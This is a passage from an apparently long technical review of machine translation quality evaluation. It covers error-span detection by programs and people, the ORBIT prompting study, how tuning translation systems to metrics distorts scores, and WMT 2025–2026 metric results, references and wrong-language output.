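| Program | Exact match, pooled | Any overlap, pooled | Partial credit, pooled | Character count, pooled | Partial credit, averaged per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
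| xCOMET-XXL | 11 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| AIP, secondary entry | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| AutoLQA-4.1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

AutoLQA-4.1 marked very little, so it ranked last or nearly last when scores were pooled across translations but first when they were averaged per translation. Perrella and colleagues recommend giving partial credit and pooling the marks. By that measure, Qwen3 235B, a general-purpose model not fine-tuned for this task, did best with 22.4. The version of GemSpanEval that doesn't use a reference translation scored 20.6, and xCOMET-XXL scored 18.3.

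### Programs against a second annotator

The next table compares three programs with the second human annotation from WMT's 2025 task, which covered 14 language pairs. The scores are character-level F1 against the first annotation, with half credit for the correct location but the wrong severity.

| Language pair | xCOMET-XXL | GemSpanEval | AIP | Second annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Maasai | 17.3 | 35.4 | 28.3 | 93.4 |
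| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11.5 | 20.6 | 4.6 | 78.0 |
| English–Icelandic | 28.7 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 38.2 |
| Czech–German | 8.7 | 10.0 | 15.1 | 35.0 |
| English–Chinese | 6.8 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 12.3 |
| English–Japanese | 5.9 | 5.9 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 11.9 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 40.0 |

(Lavie and colleagues give the human average as 47.5, but their figures for the 14 language pairs average 40.0.)

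The highest human figures come from translations that were almost entirely wrong. Many Maasai segments contained invented text, and many Arabic ones were in the wrong dialect, so both annotators marked the whole segment. The programs did surprisingly badly on these. For Chinese and Japanese, even the two human annotations had little in common. Perrella and colleagues also warn that the same person may have made both annotations of a translation, which could make the human figures too high.

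They therefore made their own comparison on older MQM data, where three people had annotated each translation. They used one set of annotations as the standard and scored the other two sets and four language models against it, using partial credit and pooled marks.

| Data | Two human annotators | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6 and 41.3 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
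| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 and 30.0 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7 and 38.2 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8 and 42.1 | 40.0 | 39.8 |

The models did about as well as people when Chinese was involved, but clearly worse for English into German. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports a similar gap on the 2023 data using a different measure. Agreement between people had an F1 of 0.51, while agreement between people and four language models ranged from 0.39 to 0.44.

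Proietti, Perrella and Navigli had found in 2025 that metrics matched or beat human annotators on the same data when the comparison used scores instead of marked errors. The two results are compatible because a program can get the right score by marking the wrong words. If it marks "on Monday" in Translation A as a major error and overlooks the missing "not", its penalty is still 5, the same as a correct annotator's. A test that checks the location of the error would catch this mistake.

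Error detection became more central in 2026. WMT automatically converted the errors each program marked into quality scores and labels for error-free segments, so one entry could compete in all three tasks, across 21 language pairs. The human evaluation was also much larger. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that it contains 561,481 marked errors, 49.1% of them major and the rest minor.

One of the entries, FACET, sends three separate requests to GPT-4.1 mini. The first compares each segment with its source, the second checks the translation's grammar and style without the source, and the third reads the whole translated document for names or terms that change between passages. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) wrote *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* before WMT released the human annotations, so they could not measure FACET's accuracy. They found that the document check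 changed 10.1% of scores but no system's place in the ranking.

FACET also gave its highest ranking to machine translations that people had corrected, and ranked translations that people had written from scratch in the middle. Kim and colleagues suggest that the corrected translations may be more polished, or that the model may be too lenient towards wording that stays close to the source.

### The ORBIT study

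The strongest results so far come from ORBIT, a set of methods that Popov and colleagues at the technology company Yandex developed in their study of prompts and models. Three professional linguists annotated each of the study's 600 English-to-Russian translations. The researchers used two sets of annotations as the standard and the third to measure how well experts agree.

The experts followed RATE, Yandex's protocol, which has five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The results below use the any-overlap rule with pooled marks. "Serious errors found" is the share of errors at the two highest levels that an annotator or program marked at all.

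| Annotator or program | F1 | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own annotators | 20.6 | 26.6% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 24.3 | 33.5% |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 31.3 | 45.0% |
| Bilingual person without translation training | 42.8 | 55.7% |
| Expert | 45.5 | 65.3% |
| ORBIT, one request to GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 74.7% |
| ORBIT, three models combined | 52.1 | 82.0% |

GEMBA-MQM and the simpler version of ORBIT used the same language model here, so the difference of 17 points comes from the prompt. ORBIT's prompt contains brief instructions and two worked examples, chosen to cover as many kinds and severities of error as possible. Several experts annotated the examples together and settled their disagreements. With an earlier model, GPT-5.2, two such examples raised F1 from 39.3 to 44.8, while examples from WMT's ordinary annotations lowered it to 37.0. Adding more examples made little difference.

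The combined version collects separate error lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then has Claude merge them. Merging three lists from repeated runs of one model gave an F1 of 50.8, so the variety of models accounts for only part of the gain. Adding two weaker models reduced F1 to 50.3 because they contributed more false alarms. F1 fell to 48.0 when GPT-5.4 did the merging instead of Claude.

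Popov and colleagues describe this as expert-level detection at roughly a twentieth of the cost of experts, though the prices in their cost table imply about one twenty-eighth. The claim depends partly on the any-overlap rule, which Perrella and colleagues had shown to favour long marks. Popov and colleagues kept the rule despite this objection because they wanted to test whether a program finds the right error, not whether it marks the exact boundaries. With partial credit, the experts' precision fell by 5.7 points, while the single-request versions of ORBIT lost 14 to 20 points because they marked too many words around each error. The published figures then imply an F1 of about 40 for the experts and 35 for ORBIT with GPT-5.4, which puts the experts ahead instead of ORBIT.

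In a third comparison, GPT-5.4 judged whether two marks described the same error, regardless of their boundaries. The experts scored 53.1, the single-request versions between 51.7 and 54.1, and the combined version 56.4. This comparison is closer to what an editor cares about, but GPT-5.4 was judging lists it had helped write.

The protocol also favours ORBIT. RATE's experts marked about five errors per translation, mostly in fluency, even though the translations were good. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found that RATE annotators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked, while WMT's annotators marked only 21% of RATE's. ORBIT's instructions and examples match the RATE standard, whereas xCOMET was trained on MQM annotations and GEMBA-MQM's prompt follows MQM. Some of ORBIT's lead therefore comes from marking as many small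 faults as RATE's experts did.

Popov and colleagues tested this by applying ORBIT, with its Russian examples unchanged, to five other language pairs annotated under MQM or ESA. They also tested a simple prompt adapted from ESA's instructions for human annotators. The table again shows F1 under the any-overlap rule.

| Language pair and protocol | Second annotator | GEMBA-MQM | ESA-style prompt | ORBIT, one request | ORBIT, combined |
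|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, MQM | 35.7 | 32.5 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| Chinese–English, MQM | 42.9 | 35.2 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Czech–German, ESA | 27.2 | 19.3 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 30.4 |
| English–Italian, ESA | 22.6 | 13.2 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 18.2 |
| English–Chinese, ESA | 16.7 | 18.5 | 21.7 | 18.3 | 16.1 |

ORBIT did best on the MQM data, so its design is useful beyond Russian and beyond RATE. On the ESA data, the simple ESA-style prompt did better in all three cases. ESA annotators mark few errors, so many of ORBIT's extra marks counted as false alarms. For English into Chinese, only 9% of the combined version's marks matched a human one. Some of the others were probably real errors that the annotators left unmarked, but it's impossible to tell how many from this data. None of the six language pairs includes a language with little training text, such as Maasai, so the results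 don't show whether ORBIT would work for such languages.

A person could check the extra marks, and Popov and colleagues tried this in a small trial on another 600 English-to-Russian translations. Experts first annotated the translations alone, then revised their work after reading ORBIT's list. Their marks rose from 5.6 to 7.0 per translation, fewer than the 8.1 on ORBIT's list, so they did not accept everything on it. The trial did not assess whether their changes were right. The experts may have noticed errors they had missed, or they may have followed the list in marking things that were not errors.

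## When translation systems are tuned to the metric

Developers use metrics to build translation systems as well as to judge them. They may therefore score translations with the same metric they used to choose them, and any error the metric misses can become more common without lowering the score. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues call this metric interference (*Adding Chocolate to MINT*, 2025). The problem dates back at least to statistical systems tuned to BLEU, but neural metrics can now influence a system at several points.

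### How a metric enters a translation system

A neural translation system calculates a probability for every possible next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while beam search keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step. The system can also generate many candidate translations by choosing words partly at random, then use a metric to pick one.

The simplest way to tune a system's output to a metric is quality-estimation reranking. A metric that needs no reference scores each candidate translation against the source, and the system outputs the highest-scoring one.

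Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, uses a metric that does need a reference. Since no human translation is available, the other candidates stand in for it. From N candidates y₁…yₙ, the system picks the candidate h with the highest value of

(1/N) × Σ u(h, yᵢ)

where u(h, yᵢ) is the metric's score for h with yᵢ as the reference. Suppose that a system has produced Translation A ("The committee did approve the plan on Monday"), B ("On Monday the panel rejected the proposal") and C ("The committee did not approve the proposal on Monday"). With invented scores from a metric that recognises negation, the calculation is:

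| Candidate | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.77 |

The method picks C because it is the most like the other candidates. If the system had dropped "not" from most of its candidates, the method would have picked a translation like A instead. It also takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 candidates require a million comparisons for each source sentence.

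A metric can also influence the system during training. In data filtering, it scores existing translations and developers train only on the best ones. In reinforcement learning, the system translates a text, the metric scores the result, and training makes high-scoring translations more likely. Google trained TranslateGemma this way. Pombal and colleagues called these two uses indirect interference and expected them to distort scores less than letting the metric choose the final translation.

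### Gains that human raters confirmed

The translation to which a system assigns the highest probability is often not the best. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, give the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", meaning it was predictable. Beam search produced the literal "with announcement". The system gave this a far higher probability than two correct human translations, "predictably" and "on cue".

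They generated 1,000 candidates for each sentence, chose among them by MBR with several metrics, and had professional translators annotate the chosen translations under MQM. The table shows the results for English into German. The two versions of BLEURT are later, multilingual ones.

| Translation | MQM error score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.030 | 34.3 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.855 | 34.7 |
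| MBR with chrF | 2.139 | 34.2 |
| MBR with YiSi-1 | 2.445 | 34.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 1.571 | 29.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 1.661 | 25.4 |
| Human | 0.388 | 31.5 |

Both versions of BLEURT chose significantly better translations than beam search. The second version reduced major omissions from 18 to 7 and major terminology errors from 151 to 98. A developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected these translations because their wording was less predictable. BLEURT's choices were also better from German into English, but the difference was not significant.

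In the same study, MBR with a smaller translation model raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but professionals' ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. Quality-estimation reranking did badly even with the larger model. Professionals gave beam search 4.47 and MBR with BLEURT 4.67, but gave only 4.05 and 3.44 to translations picked by two early reference-free versions of COMET. Some of these translations were unrelated to the source. MBR is less likely to pick such translations because they resemble few of the other candidates.

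### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR to look for errors that COMET overlooks. For each sentence translated between English and German, they used COMET to select one of 100 candidates. The selected translations gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band, and misspelled the name of Algeria's President Tebboune as "Tebboene". In several such cases, most of the candidates had the number or name right.

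Amrhein and Sennrich checked the numbers in the translations by hand. In translations selected using BLEU or chrF++, about 4.5% of numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% for a version of COMET trained on slider ratings and 16.6% for one trained on MQM scores.

They then made small changes to good translations and measured how far the score from the first version of COMET fell. From German into English, with human references, changing one digit in a number lowered the score by an average of 0.041. Changing one letter in an ordinary noun, a harmless misspelling, lowered it by 0.410, ten times as much as the false number did.

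Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 added examples that had altered numbers and names and correspondingly lower scores, but this only partly solved the problem. Translations selected with the retrained COMET still had more mismatched numbers and names than those produced by beam search. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-RoBERTa, the network inside COMET, represents different numbers in much the same way.

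Beam search made the fewest of these errors, so COMET's weakness did less harm when it was only used to score beam search translations. A metric used to pick the best of 100 candidates has far more chances to select one with an error it can't detect.

### Gains that people did not see

By 2024, translation systems were much better, and Google researchers could no longer confirm the earlier gains. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) used various metrics to select from 128 candidate translations that Gemini 1.0 Pro generated for each segment. The table compares greedy decoding with reranking by MetricX-QE, the version of MetricX that needs no reference, averaged over 14 language pairs.

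| Judged by | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

Human raters annotated 400 segments in each of six language pairs under MQM and found the reranked translations worse overall, although MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi scored them as better. None of the eight metrics Kovacs and colleagues tested this way generally improved on greedy decoding when used alone. In four cases, including MetricX for Chinese into English, the result was significantly worse.

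The chosen translations often read better but were less accurate. On Chinese user reviews, MBR with MetricX cut the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 and raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one text, a buyer asks whether an order has shipped and the seller replies "not yet". MetricX and xCOMET both chose a version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock.

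Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains from tuning were mainly in fluency and style, which modern language models already handle well, so tuning now brings only the harm. This is plausible but untested. Their study also used only one translation model and one rater per translation.

Word matching can't settle such disagreements either. chrF fell in this experiment and the raters found the translations no better, but BLEU fell just as clearly in the 2021 experiment, where the raters preferred the new translations.

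### Measuring metric interference and correcting for it

Pombal and colleagues tested the weaker, indirect kind of interference by training a small Gemma model four times, each time on 80,000 translations selected from 10 million. They selected the translations at random once and used a metric the other three times. The table shows results for English into Chinese. None of the three neural metrics used a reference translation.

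| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 24.4 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.6 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 26.1 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 24.0 |

Each neural metric gave its best score to the model trained on data selected using that metric. Most scores were better than those from random selection, so filtering probably helped, but the table can't show which filter was best.

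The distortion was stronger with MBR. When COMET was used to choose among 20 candidates, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Under the thresholds in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, a COMET gain of that size should match human preferences more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this is probably too optimistic for a system that used COMET to choose its output. They found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT's 2024 evaluation. MBR with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less, probably because the two metrics have similar designs and training data.

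Their correction, MintAdjust, estimates what the interfering metric's score would have been without the tuning:

1. It collects scores from several metrics for translations by systems that did not use the interfering metric.
2. It learns to predict the interfering metric's score from the others.
3. For the tuned system, it replaces the actual score with the predicted one.

For example, if a translation's scores on other metrics normally go with a COMET score of 0.85, MintAdjust would use roughly 0.85 even if COMET gave 0.90. On the 2024 data, MintAdjust ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs, especially among the better systems. It also needs no human ratings. But users have to know which metric influenced the system, and the prediction can't correct for a type of error that all the other metrics miss.

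### WMT 2025 with and without tuned systems

Lavie and colleagues recalculated each metric's agreement with human rankings in WMT's 2025 evaluation after removing the competing translation systems that might have been tuned to metrics. The remaining systems, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services, were very unlikely to have been tuned this way. The figures are soft pairwise accuracies, averaged over 14 language pairs.

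| Metric | All systems | Without likely tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Results for COMET-22 and related metrics improved most, as expected if developers had tuned systems to them. Results for chrF, which developers were unlikely to have tuned to, barely changed. The metrics and human ratings stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the change in which systems were compared. COMET-22's poor result in 2025 therefore understates how well it ranks untuned systems.

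This was not a controlled experiment, however. Lavie and colleagues had to judge which systems were likely to have been tuned, and the ones they removed probably differed in other ways, such as size and training data. The general-purpose models they kept may also have learned from metric scores.

The sentinel improved more than COMET-22, even though hardly anyone would tune a system to a metric that ignores the source. The sentinel uses the same kind of network as COMET and similar training data, so systems tuned to COMET may have learned features that raise both scores. Another possible explanation is that the remaining systems are easier for such networks to rank.

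Even without the likely tuned systems, COMET-22 remained 0.07 behind GPT-4.1, half the original gap. At most, tuning explains part of its disadvantage.

### Language-model judges as targets

Translation systems can also be tuned to language-model judges, despite GPT-4.1's stable result. WMT's organisers included GEMBA-ESA in their 2025 automatic ranking partly to reduce the bias towards reranked translations, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* notes that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward for training.

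Cohere used a language-model judge throughout the development of its 2026 translation model, according to *North Small Translate*. The judge identified texts that an early version already translated well, so the developers could leave them out of the training data. It also compared candidate translations for that data, and the developers kept only those that scored above 70 on GEMBA-ESA. Later, the judge supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

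Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's average GEMBA-ESA score, which went from 80.1 to 80.0. Accuracy improved, but translation into a few languages with little training text got worse, which the developers attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. They recovered some of the lost quality with another round of training.

The developers also used GEMBA to compare the finished model with its rivals. On WMT's 2026 texts, the model scored 83.6 and Google Translate 68.2. On an older test set scored by xCOMET, Google Translate was slightly ahead, 80.8 to 80.6. GEMBA may reflect a real advantage that xCOMET misses, or it may overrate the model because the model was trained to score well on it. Only human ratings could show which explanation is right.

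Pombal and colleagues tested language-model judges by using them for MBR decoding from Chinese into English. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose the translations, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Trained metrics show the same pattern, although the study had no human ratings of these translations.

### Other metrics, ensembles and human raters

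The usual precaution is to evaluate a system with a metric that wasn't used to build it. Gowda did this in the 2026 paper *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank*, which tested compressed versions of Gemma 3. Gowda used a small metric called Cometoid to choose the best of four candidate translations, then scored the results with two other metrics. For one version, the CometKiwi-XXL score rose from 65.4 to 66.3 and the MetricX error score fell from 5.57 to 5.47. But these are also neural metrics trained on human ratings, and Kovacs and colleagues had found that scores from such metrics can improve together even when people see no improvement. Gowda had no human ratings of the output and did not claim that people would notice the differences.

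Using several metrics to choose the translation works better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked all 128 candidates under each metric and took the one with the best average rank. Human raters found the results of one such ensemble significantly better than greedy decoding, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. When one metric overrates a bad translation, the others can lower its average rank. CometKiwi, for instance, gave the false "in stock" translation a low score. But every metric in the ensemble becomes less reliable for evaluating the final system.

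Averaging metrics for the evaluation itself is less reliable, because trained metrics tend to make the same mistakes. WMT's 2025 automatic ranking combined three trained metrics with two language-model judges. For English into Egyptian Arabic, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first, with the best or joint best score from all three trained metrics. But GPT-4.1, one of the judges, gave it 75.0 and gave 84.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished eighth. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether tuning caused the trained metrics and GPT-4.1 to disagree.

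Human evaluation is still the safest check, because developers can't consult professional translators millions of times during training. Kovacs and colleagues recommend human evaluation whenever a system has used a metric to choose its output.

### Hand-written checks

Another remedy is to have people write down in advance what a translation must get right. For the German sentence about the committee, the rule might be that the translation must not suggest the committee approved the plan. Translation A fails and B passes, regardless of their wording.

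*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages, with an average of 1.8 such rules each. One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all broke the rule for that example by using a Czech word for female nurses.

Contributors tested their sentences on up to ten translation models and could submit only sentences that nearly all the models failed. They also had to supply a human translation that passed, and a second speaker of both languages reviewed each submission. A language model evaluates new systems by checking each translation against the rules, which costs about $1 per thousand checks.

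The next table compares this method with a general request for a score and with the reference-free 2022 version of COMET. Gemma 4 did both the checking and the general scoring. The last two columns show human scores for a smaller sample, first without the rules and then with them.

| Translator | Passed all rules | Gemma 4's score | COMET, no reference | People, without rules | People, with rules |
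|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | 78.3 | 60.4 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 | 64.6 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0% | 84.8 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 | 69.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

COMET ranked the four in the reverse of the human order. Gemma 4 ranked its own translations first when asked for a general score, but not when given specific rules to check. A model that misses that the nurses are men when translating will probably miss the same mistake when judging, whereas a rule specifies what to check. Across all the translators that people rated, rankings based on the rules had an average Kendall's τ of 0.905 with the human ranking, compared with 0.349 for general judges and 0.162 for metrics.

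These figures are based on only seven translators, and the human translations had an advantage because the same contributors wrote the rules. The examples are deliberately unusual, so a pass rate of 44% doesn't mean that Gemini mistranslates most ordinary sentences. A translation can satisfy every rule and still contain other errors.

Developers could also tune their systems to the rules. When Zouhar and colleagues showed language models the rules before the models translated, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. The researchers ask developers not to train on the benchmark and plan to keep adding examples that current models fail.

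## How the generations compare on the same translations

WMT's yearly evaluation runs word-overlap, embedding-based and trained metrics, along with language-model judges, on the same translations and compares the results with the same human scores. When developers test a new metric themselves, they usually choose the rival metrics and the data. Trained metrics led the WMT evaluation for three years in a row, until 2025.

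### From "Stop Using BLEU" to 2025

In 2022, MetricX and COMET-22 ranked systems far more accurately than BLEU, and the organisers put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their results paper. Trained metrics led again in 2023, although the organisers found that poor human references had distorted some of the results. In 2024 they asked whether metrics trained on the output of older systems would still work on translations by large language models. The metrics did, and MetricX and xCOMET ranked highest. But each of these comparisons relied mainly on three language pairs.

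The 2025 evaluation covered 16 language pairs and 48 metrics. Twelve of the metrics were general-purpose language models given a simple request for a score, without examples. The table shows results that Lavie and colleagues averaged over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The first column of figures gives soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how well a metric ranks systems. The second gives tie-calibrated accuracy, which measures how well it ranks translations of the same segment.

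| Metric | Type | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Embeddings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character matching | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Word matching | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Language model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |

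BLEU beat COMET-22 at both levels, though barely on segments. TASER-Ref had the highest average across the two levels, at 0.698, followed by YiSi-1 at 0.674.

TASER-Ref is OpenAI's o3 with detailed instructions and a human reference. Without the reference, its accuracy fell from 0.549 to 0.499 on segments but only from 0.846 to 0.833 on systems. MetricX-25 also did better with a reference. For the two language pairs without references, English into Italian and English into Maasai, GEMBA-v2 ranked systems best, at 0.764, and tied with MetricX-25 on segments.

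### Ranking systems well and segments badly

Averaging removes much of a judge's random error. Suppose system X is 2 points better than system Y on every segment, and a judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The judge will rank X's translation of a given segment above Y's only 54% of the time, but over 400 segments it will give X the higher average 97% of the time.

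Claude 4's 0.352 is lower than random scoring would get. People had tied about 19% of the pairs of translations. A program that assigned random scores with many decimal places would almost never produce ties, so it would order about half of the remaining 81% correctly and get about 0.40. Yet Claude 4 was among the best at ranking systems, so it can't have been ordering translations at random, and random error can't fully explain its low score.

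Ties are the likely reason. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of translations, people tie 19 pairs, and a judge that uses few distinct scores ties 60, including 13 that people also tied. The judge orders 22 of the other 40 pairs correctly. Counting the 13 shared ties as correct too, its accuracy is 35%. But it agrees with people on 65% of the 34 pairs that neither tied. Tie calibration can turn small differences into ties, but it can't separate two equal scores. YiSi-1 and chrF rarely give equal scores, so they don't have this problem.

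The low figure therefore reflects a real limitation of the scores, but a figure below chrF's doesn't mean that Claude 4 understood the translations poorly.

### Possible causes of the reversal

Lavie and colleagues suggest several causes: harder source texts, longer segments, fewer segments per language pair, more languages, and a wider range of translation quality. Tuned translation systems also account for part of COMET-22's poor result. Plain pairwise accuracy gave almost the same system-level results, so the choice of measure doesn't explain them.

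Longer segments probably helped the simple metrics. In a single sentence, a few synonyms can ruin a word-matching score, as they did for Translation B, "On Monday the panel rejected the proposal". Over a paragraph, the effects of word choice partly average out, which is why BLEU's inventors intended it for whole test sets. COMET-22 learned mostly from single sentences, and it averages word vectors, which may lose detail in a paragraph.

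The organisers had a program select source texts that looked difficult to translate. This could also favour metrics that need no training, because harder texts differ more from those in the older ratings that trained metrics learned from. Having fewer segments makes every result less certain, but that should move metrics up and down at random, so it wouldn't explain why YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore all rose to the top.

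The new languages are hard for trained metrics, which had few or no ratings to learn from in languages such as Maasai and Bhojpuri. But *In the Blind* reports weak results even without those two. It tested three reference-free trained metrics on 25,824 translations from the 2025 evaluation, covering seven language pairs with target languages such as German, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. The average Kendall's τ for ranking systems was 0.29 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. On single segments, each matched human preferences only 56% to 58% of the time.

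Unfamiliar languages are therefore not the whole explanation. However, this test did not include chrF or YiSi-1, and some of the translation systems had probably been tuned to trained metrics. Because so much changed at once in 2025, we can't tell from the results how much each change mattered. Rating the same texts again sentence by sentence would at least isolate the effect of length, but that would require another human evaluation.

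### Poor references

Annotators in 2025 also rated the human references, without assuming they were correct. In five language pairs, including English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, the reference alone ranked first. In three others, many machine translations were rated higher. The reference ranked between 9th and 11th of 19 for English into Russian, between 11th and 13th of 19 for English into Chinese, and between 9th and 12th of 21 for Czech into German.

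Lavie and colleagues compared how well each metric ranked systems in these two groups. The figures below are the change in agreement from the pairs with good references to those with poor ones.

| Metric | Uses the reference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | Yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | Yes | −0.151 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.030 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | No | +0.178 |
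| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No | +0.199 |

The two small language models never received the references, so the references can't explain their gains. The gains more likely come from the languages, since small models handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reference quality. But the metrics that depend most on the reference became much worse on languages that should have been easier, and poor references are still the best explanation for that decline.

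For 2026, ten language pairs had no human reference. *In the Blind* built substitutes by having seven models translate 3,277 documents under various prompts and using reference-free metrics to pick one translation of each document. It tested the substitutes on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch. chrF's ranking of 30 systems had a τ of 0.83 with the human ranking when it used the substitutes as references, and 0.82 when it used the human translations.

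This result is encouraging for anyone who can't afford human references, but it covers only chrF and six language pairs. The substitutes also favoured GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of them. It got the highest chrF score of any system, while human raters placed it eighth.

Human raters later scored the substitutes that the metrics had selected. Those by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest models, scored within two points of the best competing systems. Those by a smaller open translation model scored 14 to 17 points below the best systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own translations scored almost the same on both groups of documents, which indicates that the metrics had selected worse translations in the second group, not simply that its documents were harder.

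### The wrong language, dialect or script

Several systems in 2025 produced text that was useless to the intended readers. They wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The organisers had used automatic scores to choose systems for human evaluation, and those scores had not revealed the problem.

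Lavie and colleagues defined a translation as catastrophic if the first annotator scored it below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they then chose the cut-off score that best separated these translations from the rest. The table shows F1 in percent, with the second annotator treated as another metric.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
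| Second annotator | 98 | 86 | 78 | 46 | 24 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 73 | 61 | 49 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 74 | 39 | 54 | 23 | 15 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 42 | 30 | 44 | 18 | 12 |
| chrF | 80 | 17 | 36 | 41 | 17 | 9 |
| Sentinel, source only | 76 | 8 | 18 | 26 | 14 | 13 |

The Arabic figures are less impressive than they look, because COMET-22 and Claude 4 scored barely higher than the sentinel, which reached 76% without receiving the translation. Flagging every translation would also score 76% if about 61% of them were catastrophic. The second annotator scored almost perfectly.

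People had a clear advantage only in the first three languages, where the fault was often the wrong language, dialect or script. In the other three, the two annotators often disagreed about which translations were catastrophic, and some programs matched or beat the second annotator. The cut-offs came from the test data, so the programs would probably do worse in ordinary use. chrF's result for Serbian is odd, because Latin letters don't match Cyrillic ones and should have produced very low scores.

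The same weakness affected the substitute references for 2026. The team first chose them by combining the rankings from MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as being in the wrong language. It had mistaken Indonesian for Malay in nine of them, which left 145 in the wrong language. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of the 198 that should have been in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian.

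Choosing the candidate most similar to other highly ranked ones still left 87 flagged documents, because several candidates in the same wrong language resemble each other. A simpler method left none. The team measured each candidate's score in standard deviations from the average for that document. If the identification program detected the wrong language, they subtracted up to three standard deviations, in proportion to the program's confidence. This method can penalise correct text, as with the Indonesian documents, so it depends on a good identification program.

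### Challenge sets

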